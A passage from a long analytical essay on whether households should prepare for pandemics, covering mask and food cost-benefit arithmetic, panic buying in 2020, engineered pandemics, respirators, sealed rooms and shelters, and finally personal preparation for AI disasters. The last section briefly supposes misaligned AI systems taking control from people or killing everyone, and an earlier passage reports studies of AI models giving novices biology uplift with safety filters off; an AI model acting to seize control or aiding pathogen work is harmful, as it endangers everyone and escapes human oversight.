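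He illustrated this with a survey he had run for a forum on probabilistic reasoning. Many frequent users had paid for cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's brain in the hope of revival, and they put the chance that it would work at 12 per cent. People with no interest in cryonics put it at 15 per cent. The two groups disagreed about what to do with a small chance of a very large benefit.

Alexander explained official advice on masks in the same way. Few good trials had tested masks, so officials treated "not proven to work" as "does not work". He thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that masks helped, which was enough to justify a small expense and some discomfort. He also thought journalists who reassured readers in February should have asked experts how confident they were and, if the experts saw a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, reported that in the headline.

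His best example was Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. On 6 February she wrote that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible. That forecast turned out wrong, but soon afterwards she urged readers to buy food and other essentials, which turned out to be the right advice.

The earlier mask calculation supports him. Suppose someone in mid-February 2020 believed there was a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill 0.2 per cent of people, and that wearing a respirator would halve their risk. The mask was then worth 0.10 × 0.002 × 0.5 × $14 million, or $1,400. At a probability of 3 per cent it was worth $420. A $60 mask would have been worth buying at any probability above about 0.4 per cent. The superforecasters' probability of a pandemic should also have been higher than their 3 per cent forecast, which counted only cases by a particular date and so would have missed a slower pandemic.

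Buying extra food was even easier to justify. If nothing had happened, a family that bought three weeks of food in February would have eaten it in April and lost very little.

The argument is weaker for disruptive measures, and a government needs to be much surer of its numbers before imposing them than a person does before buying a mask. Alexander wrote that quarantine and social distancing would be worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20 per cent chance of averting catastrophe. That chance is different from the chance that a catastrophe is coming. If a pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of happening and distancing would stop it half the time, distancing has a 5 per cent chance of averting it, while millions of people lose work or schooling.

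The argument is also easier to endorse than to follow. Alexander admitted that he began preparing "half-heartedly" in mid-February and did not advise readers to prepare until early March, by which time shops were running out.

### Earlier alarms that came to nothing

Alexander chose his examples after the pandemic had happened. Someone who warns about every outbreak will eventually be right and will look wise to anyone who has forgotten the other warnings, so a fair test has to include the false alarms.

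Alexander did count one warning that did not come true. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom he praised for telling people in February 2020 to prepare, had raised an alarm about Ebola in 2014. She quoted a CDC projection of up to a million cases, but there were about 30,000, almost all in three West African countries. Alexander did not consider this a mistake, because she had said only that the epidemic might become a disaster. He added that warnings like hers might have helped to contain it. That may be true of Ebola, but the same defence could be made for any failed warning, so it cannot show that a warning was sensible.

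The value of preparing for Ebola depended on where people lived. The virus spreads through the body fluids of people who are already ill, and hospitals in rich countries can isolate them. In October 2014, schools in Texas and Ohio closed because of indirect contact with a patient, and New Jersey confined a nurse returning from Sierra Leone to a tent, although she did not have Ebola. An American family had almost no use for a respirator or three weeks of food because its chance of meeting an infected person was tiny. A mask was worth $1.40 to the family if the chance of a large American epidemic was 1 in 10,000, the epidemic would be as deadly as COVID-19, and masks would work as well against Ebola as against COVID-19.

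Applying Alexander's rule therefore requires at least a rough probability. Ebola in Ohio and the new coronavirus were both possible threats, but their probabilities differed by a factor of hundreds. Forecasters in February 2020 were wrong about the most likely outcome, but their 3 per cent estimate was still high enough for people to use in deciding what to buy.

False alarms also cost a household little if it buys supplies that last. Before COVID-19, SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016 all caused alarm in rich countries. A person who bought a $60 mask during the SARS outbreak and replaced it in 2014, when it was more than ten years old, would have spent $120 and had a usable mask in January 2020. On the estimates above, that mask was worth at least $1,800 on average. For someone under 40 it was worth between $130 and $500, which at the low end barely covers the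 cost of the two masks.

False alarms have worse consequences for officials than for individuals, because people who decide that officials overreact, as some of the New Zealanders in Gray and colleagues' study did after swine flu, are harder to warn next time. Governments therefore have good reason to be careful about how they describe a 3 per cent risk, but this doesn't apply to someone who reads the forecasts and quietly buys a mask.

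### COVID-19 and the four premises

COVID-19 somewhat supports the idea that severe pandemics are likely enough to prepare for. The support is weaker than it seems because most of the probability estimates in this report already take COVID-19 into account, and counting it again would exaggerate the risk.

COVID-19 strengthened the evidence that households can reduce harm by wearing masks and avoiding shops, but not the evidence for the standard emergency kit. Torches, radios and bottled water were almost no use. Nobody has shown that households with supplies had fewer infections, and surveys of distress have had conflicting results.

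The pandemic supports the premise that these measures are cheap, provided the household bought the supplies before late January 2020. Prices soon rose, and for a time many people could not get a respirator at any price. But the things that seem to have protected people most, such as a job they could do at home and a room to isolate in, were not things a household could buy cheaply.

The last premise, that most households have not taken useful measures, looks weak for food and strong for masks. Three-quarters of the New Yorkers in Clay and Kendra's study had two weeks of food by the summer, though some had bought it in the rush. The shortage of respirators would have been much milder if most households had already owned one. Scientific American makes the same argument for stocking basic supplies in advance.

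A deadlier pandemic would have tested the emergency supplies that went unused during COVID-19. Shops stayed open and power stations ran in 2020 because their staff kept coming to work, and the danger to most of them was modest. An American under 40 had about a 0.007 per cent chance of dying of COVID-19 in the first year. Logging, one of the most dangerous jobs in the country, kills about 0.1 per cent of its workers a year. If the disease had been a hundred times as deadly to young adults, a 30-year-old lorry driver would have faced about seven times a logger's annual risk, and might also have brought the virus home to children.

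Many drivers would probably still have gone to work, since disaster researchers have found that mass desertion is rare. But those researchers mostly studied storms and earthquakes, which end within days and don't put workers at risk of infecting their families. If a fifth of drivers, shelf-stackers and water engineers had stayed away for a month, three weeks of food could have been worth far more than the few hundred dollars calculated above, and stored water might have mattered for the first time. Respirators would also have mattered more, because a worker with a good one could have kept working with a tenth of the exposure.

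## Stockpiling before a crisis and buying during one

The effect of household stockpiling on other people depends on whether suppliers have time to replace what was bought. A family that bought a box of respirators in 2018 had no need to buy one in spring 2020, which left slightly more for hospitals. Had it waited until March 2020, it would have taken the box from a supply that factories could not expand for months.

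### A hundred households and one shop

Suppose 100 households each eat one bag of rice a week and buy it from the same shop. The shop receives 100 bags a week and keeps another 20 in reserve, and its supplier can send 10 more a week if sales rise. Then illness among the supplier's staff cuts deliveries to 60 bags a week for three weeks. The households need 300 bags over those weeks, but the shop has only 200, including the reserve.

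Twenty of the households each want three weeks of rice, or 60 bags in total. The effect on the other 80 households depends on when those twenty buy it.

| What the 20 households do | Bags left for the other 80 | Share of the 80's needs met |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing extra and share the shortage equally | 160 | 67% |
| Buy 60 extra bags over the six weeks before the crisis | 200 | 83% |
| Buy 60 bags when deliveries fall | 140 | 58% |

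In the last case, the shop has 80 bags in the first week. The 20 households take 60 of them, leaving 20 for the other 80 households.

Buying early helped only because the supplier sent 60 bags of rice that it would not otherwise have sent. If those bags had come from a wholesaler's reserve that the shop could have drawn on later, the neighbourhood would have had no more rice than before. The case for private stocks is therefore strongest for goods that factories can make more of in normal times, such as masks, and weaker for grain after a bad harvest.

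Shelves can also empty while deliveries are normal. If a shop usually sells 100 bags of rice a week and stocks 120, a 44 per cent rise in demand leaves it 24 bags short. Some customers then go without, although nobody has bought an excessive amount.

### Who emptied the shelves in 2020

In *Preparing for a pandemic*, O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021) checked March 2020 press reports that blamed stockpiling on a few greedy shoppers. They used the purchases of 17,093 British households, which scanned the barcode of everything they brought home, and compared the four weeks before the lockdown of 23 March with the same weeks of 2019. Spending on staples such as tinned food and pasta began to climb at the end of February and peaked on 14 March, at more than 80 per cent above the year before.

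Purchases of thirty of the 138 types of product rose by more than a quarter, with an average rise of 44 per cent among those thirty. About 70 per cent of this increase came from people buying the product more often, and the rest from people buying more at a time. Most of the extra purchases were by households that would not normally have bought that product in those weeks, and they usually bought it once. They made hardly any more shopping trips than usual, but were more likely to buy a product such as pasta when they went.

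Purchase limits would therefore have done little. O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two packs per trip throughout the four weeks would have cut the average rise from 44 to 34 per cent, even if nobody had got round it by going back the next day. Empty shelves probably hid some of the demand, since the scanners recorded only what people bought. The true rise in demand would then be larger, but that is no reason to think that hoarders caused it.

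The richest households increased their purchases of the thirty products by 54 per cent, and the poorest by 33 per cent. Better-off families therefore took a larger share of the shrinking stock, and poorer families went into lockdown with less.

For *Pandemic buying* (2021), Bentall, Lloyd and colleagues surveyed 2,025 adults in the UK from 23 March and 1,041 in the Irish Republic from 31 March. They asked how much more each person had bought of nine kinds of goods, from bread to batteries, on a scale from "not at all" to "very considerably". The paper reports that about three-quarters bought little or nothing extra, but its figures show that 70 per cent in the UK and 53 per cent in Ireland, or about 65 per cent overall, averaged below "very slightly". People who bought more of one thing usually bought more of everything, and toilet paper did not stand out.

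Bentall and colleagues found that people bought more if they had higher incomes, children at home, symptoms of depression, a strong fear of death or a general mistrust of others, or if they had lost income in the pandemic. People who did better on a short test of reasoning bought less. Together, the factors the study measured explained about a third of the variation in how much people bought.

The survey results and the scanner data are more consistent than they appear. Someone who bought one extra packet of rice in four weeks would honestly tick "very slightly", but millions of people doing the same can empty supermarket shelves. Some respondents may also have understated their buying out of embarrassment. In a poll cited in *The economics of panic buying*, a 2020 comment from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, only 19 per cent said that it was acceptable to stock up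 on rice or pasta.

Smith and Thomas, who linked prepping with anxiety, offer thinner evidence about the rush. Two-thirds of their participants were psychology students, most lived in Australia, and they answered between late April and August, when the first surge was over. Men reported more stockpiling than women. Seeing other people stockpile and thinking of COVID-19 as a doomsday scenario accounted for part of that gap, while living near cases or being medically vulnerable did not. Because they tested only why men and women differed, their results don't show whether nearby danger makes people in general buy more. Smith and Thomas also report that their measures explained about half of the variation in prepping, but that figure is the correlation. Squaring it gives the true share, about a quarter.

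### Why sensible people join in

The Conversation's *A toilet paper run is like a bank run* treats the rush as a coordination game, in which it is best to shop normally if everyone else does, but to get there first if others are clearing the shelves. Hakenes (2021), in *Face Masks, Yeast, and Toilet Paper*, adds that believing other people expect a shortage is enough reason to join the rush, even for a shopper who doesn't expect one.

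In *A dynamic model of rational "panic buying"*, Noda and Teramoto (2024) think that something real has to change before a run starts, whereas on these accounts a rumour alone could start one. In their model, shoppers refill their cupboards when stocks fall to a certain level, and they cannot always find what they want. If they expect shopping to become more difficult for a while, as it does when a lockdown is coming, they all refill early. The shelves empty, which makes goods harder to find, so people refill earlier still. Although every shopper acts rationally, many of the goods end up in households that need them less than others do.

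The difference matters to governments because a minister's assurance that there is plenty for everyone might stop a run driven only by rumour, but it would not remove people's reason to stay out of shops next month. The British timing does not settle the question, because Italy locked down Lombardy on 23 February and the rumours and the real news reached shoppers together.

### Waiting for the warning

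Many people who own no supplies plan to buy them when things look serious. This costs nothing in years without a crisis, takes up no cupboard space, and lets people buy what the particular emergency requires. It worked tolerably well for ordinary food in 2020. Tim Neal and Michael Keane, economists in Australia, used Google searches to track panic buying in 54 countries. According to CEPAR's *Consumer panic in the COVID-19 pandemic*, a summary from their research centre, Australians panicked fastest and most. *Reducing Panic Buying During Crisis Lockdowns* (2025) cites a finding from 54 countries that a lockdown announcement typically set off 7 to 10 days of panic buying. A household with a fortnight's food could have stayed at home during that time and shopped when the shelves were full again, but a household with three days' food, the official British amount, would have run out first.

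Waiting until a crisis to buy fails for specialist goods that few companies make. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Americans rushed to buy potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, although federal officials said that nobody in the United States was in danger. All three approved suppliers sold out within days, online prices jumped, and some customers received fakes, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Prepositioning Antibiotics for Anthrax* (2012), a report by American government advisers. Some states had already offered the pills to people living within ten miles of a nuclear plant, so those people did not need to buy them during the rush. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, patients far from the attacks likewise asked their doctors for antibiotics.

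Waiting for a warning also works less well the more people do it. Suppose the shop has 30 masks and can get no more for months. If 20 households are waiting, each gets a mask when the warning comes, and buying earlier would have gained them nothing. If all 100 are waiting, 70 go without. On Kaufman's figures, a mask bought in advance would then be worth 70 per cent of $14,000, or $9,800, to each of the 100. A person who is 90 per cent sure of finding a mask in time, as in the earlier calculation, is assuming that most other people already own one or will never want one.

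A rush on the shops also brings people together when they should keep apart. *Modeling and Simulation of COVID-19 Pandemic for Cincinnati Tri-State Area* (2020) simulated an epidemic in a population of 23,000 with and without a three-day run on grocery shops. The epidemic with the run had almost 350 more cases, equivalent to about 30,000 among Greater Cincinnati's two million people. Each version was simulated only once, so part of the difference could be chance, but an increase is plausible because shopping was a common way to catch the virus.

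### The argument over duty

In *Preparing for Coronavirus to Strike the U.S.* (Scientific American, 27 February 2020), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had warned about Ebola in 2014, argued that preparing was a civic duty. She thought many people held back because they associated stocking up with selfish men in bunkers. Slowing the epidemic would save lives, she argued, because hospitals could not treat everyone at once, but it required people to stay home and rely on a limited number of delivery drivers. A household with two or three weeks of food would leave the drivers free for the elderly, and would be less likely to catch the virus, pass it on or need a hospital bed.

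Tufekci's reasoning holds, but it depends on when people buy. If a fifth of households had each bought three extra weeks of food in the week after reading her, sales that week would have risen by 60 per cent, and British supermarket depots usually hold a week's stock at most. Spread over the year before, the same purchases would have added about 1 per cent. Late February was still far better than mid-March, because shops had a fortnight longer to reorder, but the duty Tufekci described is easiest to carry out in ordinary years, when stockpiling gets little attention. It also falls mainly on people with money to spare, who can buy early and leave more on the shelves for those who can't.

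Many shops had sold out of masks a month earlier. Tufekci told readers not to worry if they could not find any, because health workers needed them most and suppliers could never keep up if everyone bought at once. The arithmetic supports her point about supply. If each of about 125 million American households had wanted 20 N95s that spring, the total would have been 2.5 billion, more than eight months' supply for the health sector at its later rate of use. Some masks in hardware shops would never have reached a hospital anyway, so the charge that buyers took masks from nurses was truer of the surge as a whole than of each box. The charge doesn't apply to people who had bought masks in earlier years and could donate them when hospitals appealed.

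Preppers were among the harshest critics of the late buyers. MIT Technology Review reported that moderators of r/Preppers, a Reddit forum, were deleting posts about the coronavirus. One wrote that prepping meant getting ready for emergencies, "not creating a supply shortage" by suddenly needing three boxes of N95s. The moderators also pointed to people who had bought supplies in fear of SARS and still had them in their basements. They were right about the effect on supply, but wrong to suggest that the masks would go to waste this time. The unused SARS purchases were the kind of stock that does others no harm.

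Brian Pardy, a database engineer who had circulated a list of more than 70 items, defended his shopping as "moving consumption forward, not hoarding". That is fair for food he would have eaten anyway, provided the shop had time to restock. Robert Nelsen, a biotechnology investor, posted a picture of his full Costco trolley on 25 February and admitted that the picture was nearly a month old. Buying cereal and vodka in January deprived nobody, but his silence may have left other people worse off, because an earlier warning would have spread the same purchases over more weeks.

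### Do households keep what they are given?

Stockpiles help only if people still have them, in usable condition, when the emergency comes. The best test of this used antibiotics. People who inhale anthrax spores need treatment within about four days, and officials doubted they could hand out drugs to a whole city in that time. So in 2006 the CDC and the state of Missouri gave households in the St. Louis area sealed bags containing a five-day supply and told them to open the bags only if health officials said so. They randomly assigned the households to return the kits after two, four or eight months.

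CDC's *Emergency MedKit Evaluation Study Summary* (2007) reports that 3,946 of the 4,076 households that completed the study, or 97 per cent, returned their emergency medicine kit. Only 34 of the returned bags had been opened, mostly out of curiosity. Four households said they had taken the pills, two of them for a sore throat. The summary gives those four as 3 per cent, which is their share of the 130 unreturned kits; they were about 0.1 per cent of all households. More than 94 per cent of participants wanted a kit at home, and most would have paid for one, on average $23 a person.

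The Institute of Medicine's committee doubted that the public would do as well as the trial's participants. They were volunteers whom staff had screened, and each household received two $25 gift cards. The trial lasted eight months, a short time to test whether people would leave the antibiotics unused. No anthrax attack occurred during the trial, so it could not show whether people would take the pills correctly after one.

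Loss may be a bigger problem than misuse. Of the 130 households that kept their kits, 125 could not find them. If the three groups were equal in size, 3 per cent of kits were lost in just under five months, and at a constant rate more than half would be missing after ten years. A mask lost as easily would provide about three-tenths less value over the decade. The rate probably falls over time, since things tend to get lost in the first few weeks, but a household that buys a mask should still write down where it is.

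A National Academies committee advised against general home storage of antibiotics because people might misuse them, the cost was high and officials could not move the drugs after handing them out. Most of these objections apply less to masks. Using a respirator for another purpose, such as sanding a floor, does not breed resistant bacteria, and an unopened one keeps for ten years. Being able to move supplies matters a great deal after an anthrax attack on one city, when pills stored in homes elsewhere are useless, but it matters less in a pandemic, when every city needs masks within weeks of the others.

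## Engineered pandemics and household protection

The mask calculation took its odds from past pandemics, mainly those of 1918 and 2020. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has ever started a pandemic with a pathogen altered to do more harm, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds of one. Scientists have been able to alter genes for about fifty years. Even if the annual chance of such an attack had been nearly 6 per cent throughout that time, there would be a 1-in-20 chance of having seen none. The record therefore rules out only a very high risk, and the risk is probably changing as laboratory methods get cheaper.

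### Why it could be worse than 1918

A natural virus persists by spreading, and the number of people it kills is a side effect. Someone making a weapon could try for both. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study for the research organisation RAND, warn that severe attacks might approach the toll of the Black Death. They consider three scenarios, which make very different demands on a household:

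- **Fast:** a lethal disease spreads quickly from person to person.
- **Silent:** a disease infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms.
- **Saturating:** a pathogen grows and persists in the environment, so people can catch it without meeting anyone.

The usual example of a saturating threat is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life and might go unrecognised by immune systems. Nobody has made them, and nearly all scientists in the field oppose making them.

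Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that engineered pandemics are worth worrying about. He accepts that states have a strong reason not to release a contagious disease, because it would spread to their own people. But the Soviet Union broke a treaty by putting tens of thousands of scientists to work on biological weapons, including contagious ones. Terrorists may care less about the consequences for themselves. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons, though its biological attacks failed.

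Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent within a lifetime. Spread over fifty years, that is 0.02 to 0.06 per cent a year, or one to three times the yearly risk of death from natural pandemics in the mask calculation. The estimate is one person's judgement and is not based on data from past attacks. Even a tenth of it would add about 10 to 30 per cent to the natural risk.

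### How much AI adds

One fear is that AI models will give expert help to people who could not otherwise make a dangerous pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on standard tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off.

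Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

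Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. That is about 3.4 times as accurate; the paper's "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio. The contrast suggests that in mid-2025 novices struggled with handling equipment and living cells, which a chatbot could explain but not do for them.

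Neither result is very reassuring about the present. AI companies have since replaced the models in Hong and colleagues' trial with far more capable ones. The trial also left out trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may gain more from better advice. Snyder-Beattie points out that an attacker still has to obtain physical materials, so suppliers who screen orders could stop some attacks however capable the models are.

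### Reusable respirators

*The Four Pillars*, a written version of the defence plan that Snyder-Beattie promotes, compares the equipment a person could wear.

| Equipment | Share of airborne particles that reaches the wearer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | More than a tenth | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | A tenth to a hundredth | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | A hundredth to a thousandth, or less | $20–80 |
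| Hood or mask with a powered filter | About a ten-thousandth | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | About a millionth | $2,000–10,000 |

The figure for reusable respirators is far more optimistic than the tenth that American workplace regulators assume.

Against a very contagious disease, wearing a respirator consistently matters more than how well it filters. Suppose 95 per cent of unprotected people would catch the disease, and a respirator cuts the dose its wearer inhales to a tenth. Someone who wears it for two-thirds of their exposure still has a 70 per cent chance of infection. A respirator that cuts the dose to a hundredth lowers that only to 64 per cent. Wearing the original respirator for 95 per cent of the exposure lowers it to 35 per cent, and wearing the better one for that long lowers it to 16 per cent.

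Snyder-Beattie expects people to be more careful when infection would probably kill them. That is reasonable for adults on a bus, but less so for small children, who won't keep a mask on just because a disease is deadly. Reusable respirators also muffle speech and collect condensation, and Snyder-Beattie said he had not yet worn one for a full working week. He thinks the model he favours fits about 90 per cent of people at the first attempt. For a couple, the chance that at least one mask does not fit is then roughly one in five, so they should try the masks on when they buy them.

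Masks protect much better if everyone wears one that also filters exhaled breath. If each mask lets through a hundredth of the particles, transmission between two people wearing them falls to a ten-thousandth, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles. If each lets through a tenth, as regulators assume, transmission falls to a hundredth. Many reusable respirators release unfiltered breath through a valve, so they protect the wearer but not people nearby.

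### Filtered and pressurised rooms

A fan that blows outdoor air through a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter into a sealed room raises the pressure inside, so air flows out through the cracks and germs cannot drift in. Hospital cleanrooms work this way. A household would need such a room only in the saturating scenario. A disease that spreads from person to person will not blow in through the window, and Snyder-Beattie says masks are enough at first.

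The online manual *Surviving Mirror Life* aims for an indoor pressure 25 pascals above the air outside, or about one four-thousandth of an atmosphere, to resist the wind. This is difficult in ordinary houses because they leak. The manual reports that a typical older house in the north-eastern United States leaks about 4,000 cubic feet of air a minute at 50 pascals, and that careful sealing removes only a quarter to a third of that. By the usual rule for leaks, the sealed house would still need about 1,700 cubic feet of filtered air a minute to stay at 25 pascals. That is more than 400 times the air that four people need to breathe, so nearly all of it would leak out.

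About 60 per cent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, according to Snyder-Beattie, but a typical one moves perhaps 1,200 cubic feet a minute, so a family would do better to seal one room rather than try to protect the whole house. He also suggests making filters from household insulation, and says all this needs testing. *The Four Pillars* proposes spending $5–10 million a year to find out whether randomly chosen people could convert a building within two weeks. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, the British blogger chillphysicsenjoyer describes starting to seal a flat with insulation foam.

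If someone catches the disease at work, the rest of the household needs a sickroom with lower pressure than the other rooms, so that air flows in under the door and out through a fan. Pressurising the whole house does not protect them from an infected person inside it. NREL, an American government laboratory, tested simple ways of making such a sickroom in an ordinary house. It used a hospital standard of at least 2.5 pascals below the other rooms, a tenth of the pressure difference needed to resist wind.

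An air purifier also helps against a disease that spreads between people. Patel and colleagues recommend cleaning the equivalent of 2.5 roomfuls of air an hour in vital workplaces. A small home purifier can do that in a bedroom if left running at a high enough setting. Cleaner air is especially useful where masks are impractical. Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times that the US government is spending $150 million on clean-air technology, including a prototype that might one day protect children in day care.

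### Food for a long isolation

In a fast epidemic, a household that never meets anyone is safer than one that wears masks, provided it stays in long enough. Snyder-Beattie says the Omicron variant infected something like 80 per cent of people in China within six weeks, while the most ambitious international target for producing a new vaccine is 100 days. Ordinary food for a couple would cost about $1,200 for 100 days, or the $2,200 worked out earlier for six months, which leaves time to distribute the vaccine. Bulk dried food costs about half as much.

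This makes stored food much more valuable than it was during COVID-19. But three weeks of isolation will not protect a household if someone in it was already infected without knowing, and few tenants can go six months without wages unless the government helps.

The larger difficulty is that households can isolate only while other people keep the water and electricity running. *The Four Pillars* cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to keep leaving home to prevent essential services from collapsing. If each lived in a different household, between a tenth and more than a third of all homes would need masks even if they had stored food.

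### Masks for whole populations

*The Four Pillars*, the plan's public version, starts with essential workers. Its four parts are protective equipment, cleaner and safer buildings, early detection, and medicines developed after the attack. It aims to get a reusable respirator to most of the world's essential workers within 24 hours of an emergency, and estimates that 30 million masks would cover the United States for less than $500 million. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has likewise argued for equipment good enough to keep essential workers at work.

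Snyder-Beattie would go further and supply masks to everyone. He hopes to cut the price to $10 or even $5 each by using cheaper silicone and a single filter. At $10, masks for all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion. If they last 20 years in storage, as he says current tests suggest, that is 50 cents per person per year. He thinks private donors could pay for this if governments would not, and that $50 million would cover Norway. His claim that this would mean "no more pandemics in Norway" assumes that the masks would fit and that all Norwegians would wear them.

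Existing stockpiles are much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that the 540 million disposable N95s in the American national stockpile in 2022 would last 50 million essential workers barely ten days. It proposes requiring federal agencies and recipients of federal preparedness money to keep a reusable mask for each critical employee. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, granted $539,800 to a campaign to persuade Congress to stockpile better masks. The same money would buy about 54,000 masks at $10 each, so the campaign would be the better use of the money if it had even a 1-in-500 chance of securing 30 million masks.

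Governments pay less per mask than households do, and they can supply power-station workers and renters who reasonably spent their money on something else. They can also choose masks without valves, which matter more to a whole population than to any one buyer.

Households have reason to own masks because government supplies may arrive late or not at all. A government has to notice the outbreak, decide to act and deliver the masks, and if cases double every three days, a nine-day delay means eight times as many infections. Stockpiles also lose political support between pandemics, and many American states have begun discarding what they bought in 2020. A household could sensibly stop buying its own masks if its government held enough for everyone and had rehearsed delivering them. Until then, it makes sense to campaign for a public stockpile and still buy a $30 mask.

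### Home shelters

Some people are already building shelters for the saturating scenario. Rob Price interviewed one for Business Insider in 2025, in an article that Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026) reprints in Chinese. "Henry", an AI safety researcher in California, asked for a pseudonym because of the stigma attached to preppers. He planned to buy a pressurised tent of the kind sold for growing plants, stack several HEPA filters in front of the air intake, and fill the tent with supplies. He thought it might cost less than $10,000, including three years of food. At $1,200 per person per year, three years of bulk storage food would cost $7,200 for two people and $14,400 for four, so his budget would not cover a family of four.

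Ulrik Horn, a Stockholm entrepreneur, sells a ready-made version for $39,000 through the company Fonix. Price reported that Fonix had taken pre-orders. Horn's *Last Line of Defense* describes an inflatable plastic bubble for four people, which has to stand inside a garage or other building because gusts of wind could overcome its pressure. The price covers the bubble, filters, water treatment and waste system. Horn estimates that adding solar power, a year's food, a protective suit and decontamination equipment brings the total to about $63,000.

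The evidence that it would work comes mostly from the seller. Horn assumes that a single mirror microbe could kill everyone inside and that the air outside is as full of microbes as a severe dust storm. About a trillion microbes would then reach the filters in a year, so the filters must let through no more than 1 in 100 trillion to keep the chance of one getting in to 1 per cent. In the best test Horn cites, filters in series at American plutonium plants let through an average of 1 particle in a trillion, and 1 in 10 billion at worst. At those rates, between one and a hundred microbes would get in each year. Real air would usually be much cleaner than Horn assumes, but the claimed level of protection is an extrapolation.

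Horn found no experiments on whether positive pressure keeps particles out at this level, and relied on calculations and a cleanroom engineer's opinion. The posts give no test results for a finished shelter. Horn lists unsolved problems, including how to remove up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything back in, and the strain of living in a bubble for months or years. Patel and colleagues, including Horn, recommend building and testing prototypes of such safe zones.

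If avoiding a death is worth $14 million, a $63,000 shelter for four is worth its price only if it removes about a 1 in 900 chance of death for each person. Snyder-Beattie estimates a 0.25 per cent (1 in 400) chance that mirror bacteria will cause human extinction, so the shelter would have to save the family in almost half of those cases. That is too much to expect, since Horn describes the shelter as a way to hold out until people elsewhere make life outside possible again.

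### What this changes in the argument

The possibility of engineered pandemics strengthens the first premise, that severe pandemics are likely enough to prepare for, although nobody can say by how much. The exact figure hardly matters when deciding whether to buy a mask. Even if there were no natural pandemics, and only a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an engineered one that killed 1 per cent of people, a $60 mask that halved the wearer's risk of dying for ten years would be worth $70.

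The most extreme scenarios do not strengthen the case in proportion to their severity, because household measures are useless in a catastrophe that nobody survives. The second premise, that such measures reduce harm, therefore holds best for disasters somewhat worse than the 1918 influenza pandemic, in which masks and several months of food could matter more than they did in COVID-19. It is weakest where survival depends on an untested sealed room.

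The third premise holds for masks but not for shelters, and long-term food falls somewhere in between. The fourth is truer than ever, since hardly any household has a filtered room or six months of food. But a household without a $39,000 bubble is under-preparing only if the bubble is worth buying, and so far the main evidence that it is comes from its seller.

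## Whether individuals can prepare for an AI catastrophe

A respirator protects its owner from an engineered virus whether or not AI helped someone make the virus. Many people who worry about AI have a broader fear that companies may build misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that such systems could take control away from people or kill everyone. The usual argument about personal preparation doesn't quite show that stored food is irrelevant to this risk, though it may seem so.

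### The argument from the middle case

Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers someone who had asked how to prepare for AI going badly wrong. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. If AI goes well, preparing achieves nothing.
2. If AI kills everyone, preparing achieves nothing either.
3. Preparing therefore matters only in a partly survivable catastrophe, which harms or kills many people but in which what someone did beforehand affects whether they survive.
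4. So a preparation is worth making only if the probability of such a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm avoided in it, exceeds the cost.

Norman calls this the "messy middle" and gives as examples a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on essential services, riots, a war connected with AI, and a rogue system that does great damage online before people contain it.

The second step is true by definition, but the first is too strong, because a respirator also works in a natural pandemic and a family can eat its stored food. By the earlier calculations, most adults who would wear a mask should buy one even if AI never harms anybody. The remaining questions are how much AI risk strengthens the case for preparing and whether it justifies larger preparations.

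Suppose a partly survivable AI catastrophe would kill 5 per cent of people in rich countries. A $400 kit with a respirator and two weeks of supplies cuts its owner's risk of dying by a tenth. At $14 million per death avoided, the kit is worth $70,000 if the catastrophe happens. The country retreat priced earlier costs about $150,000 over ten years. It halves the risk of dying for a family of four with an even chance of reaching it in time, so it is worth $1.4 million if the catastrophe happens.

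| Chance of a partly survivable AI catastrophe in ten years | Value of the $400 kit | Value of the $150,000 retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $70 | $1,400 |
| 1% | $700 | $14,000 |
| 10% | $7,000 | $140,000 |
| 30% | $21,000 | $420,000 |

The kit is worth its cost if the chance is above about 0.6 per cent, or 1.7 per cent if assembling it takes a 40-hour week of someone's time at $20 an hour. The retreat is worth its cost only if the chance is above nearly 11 per cent.

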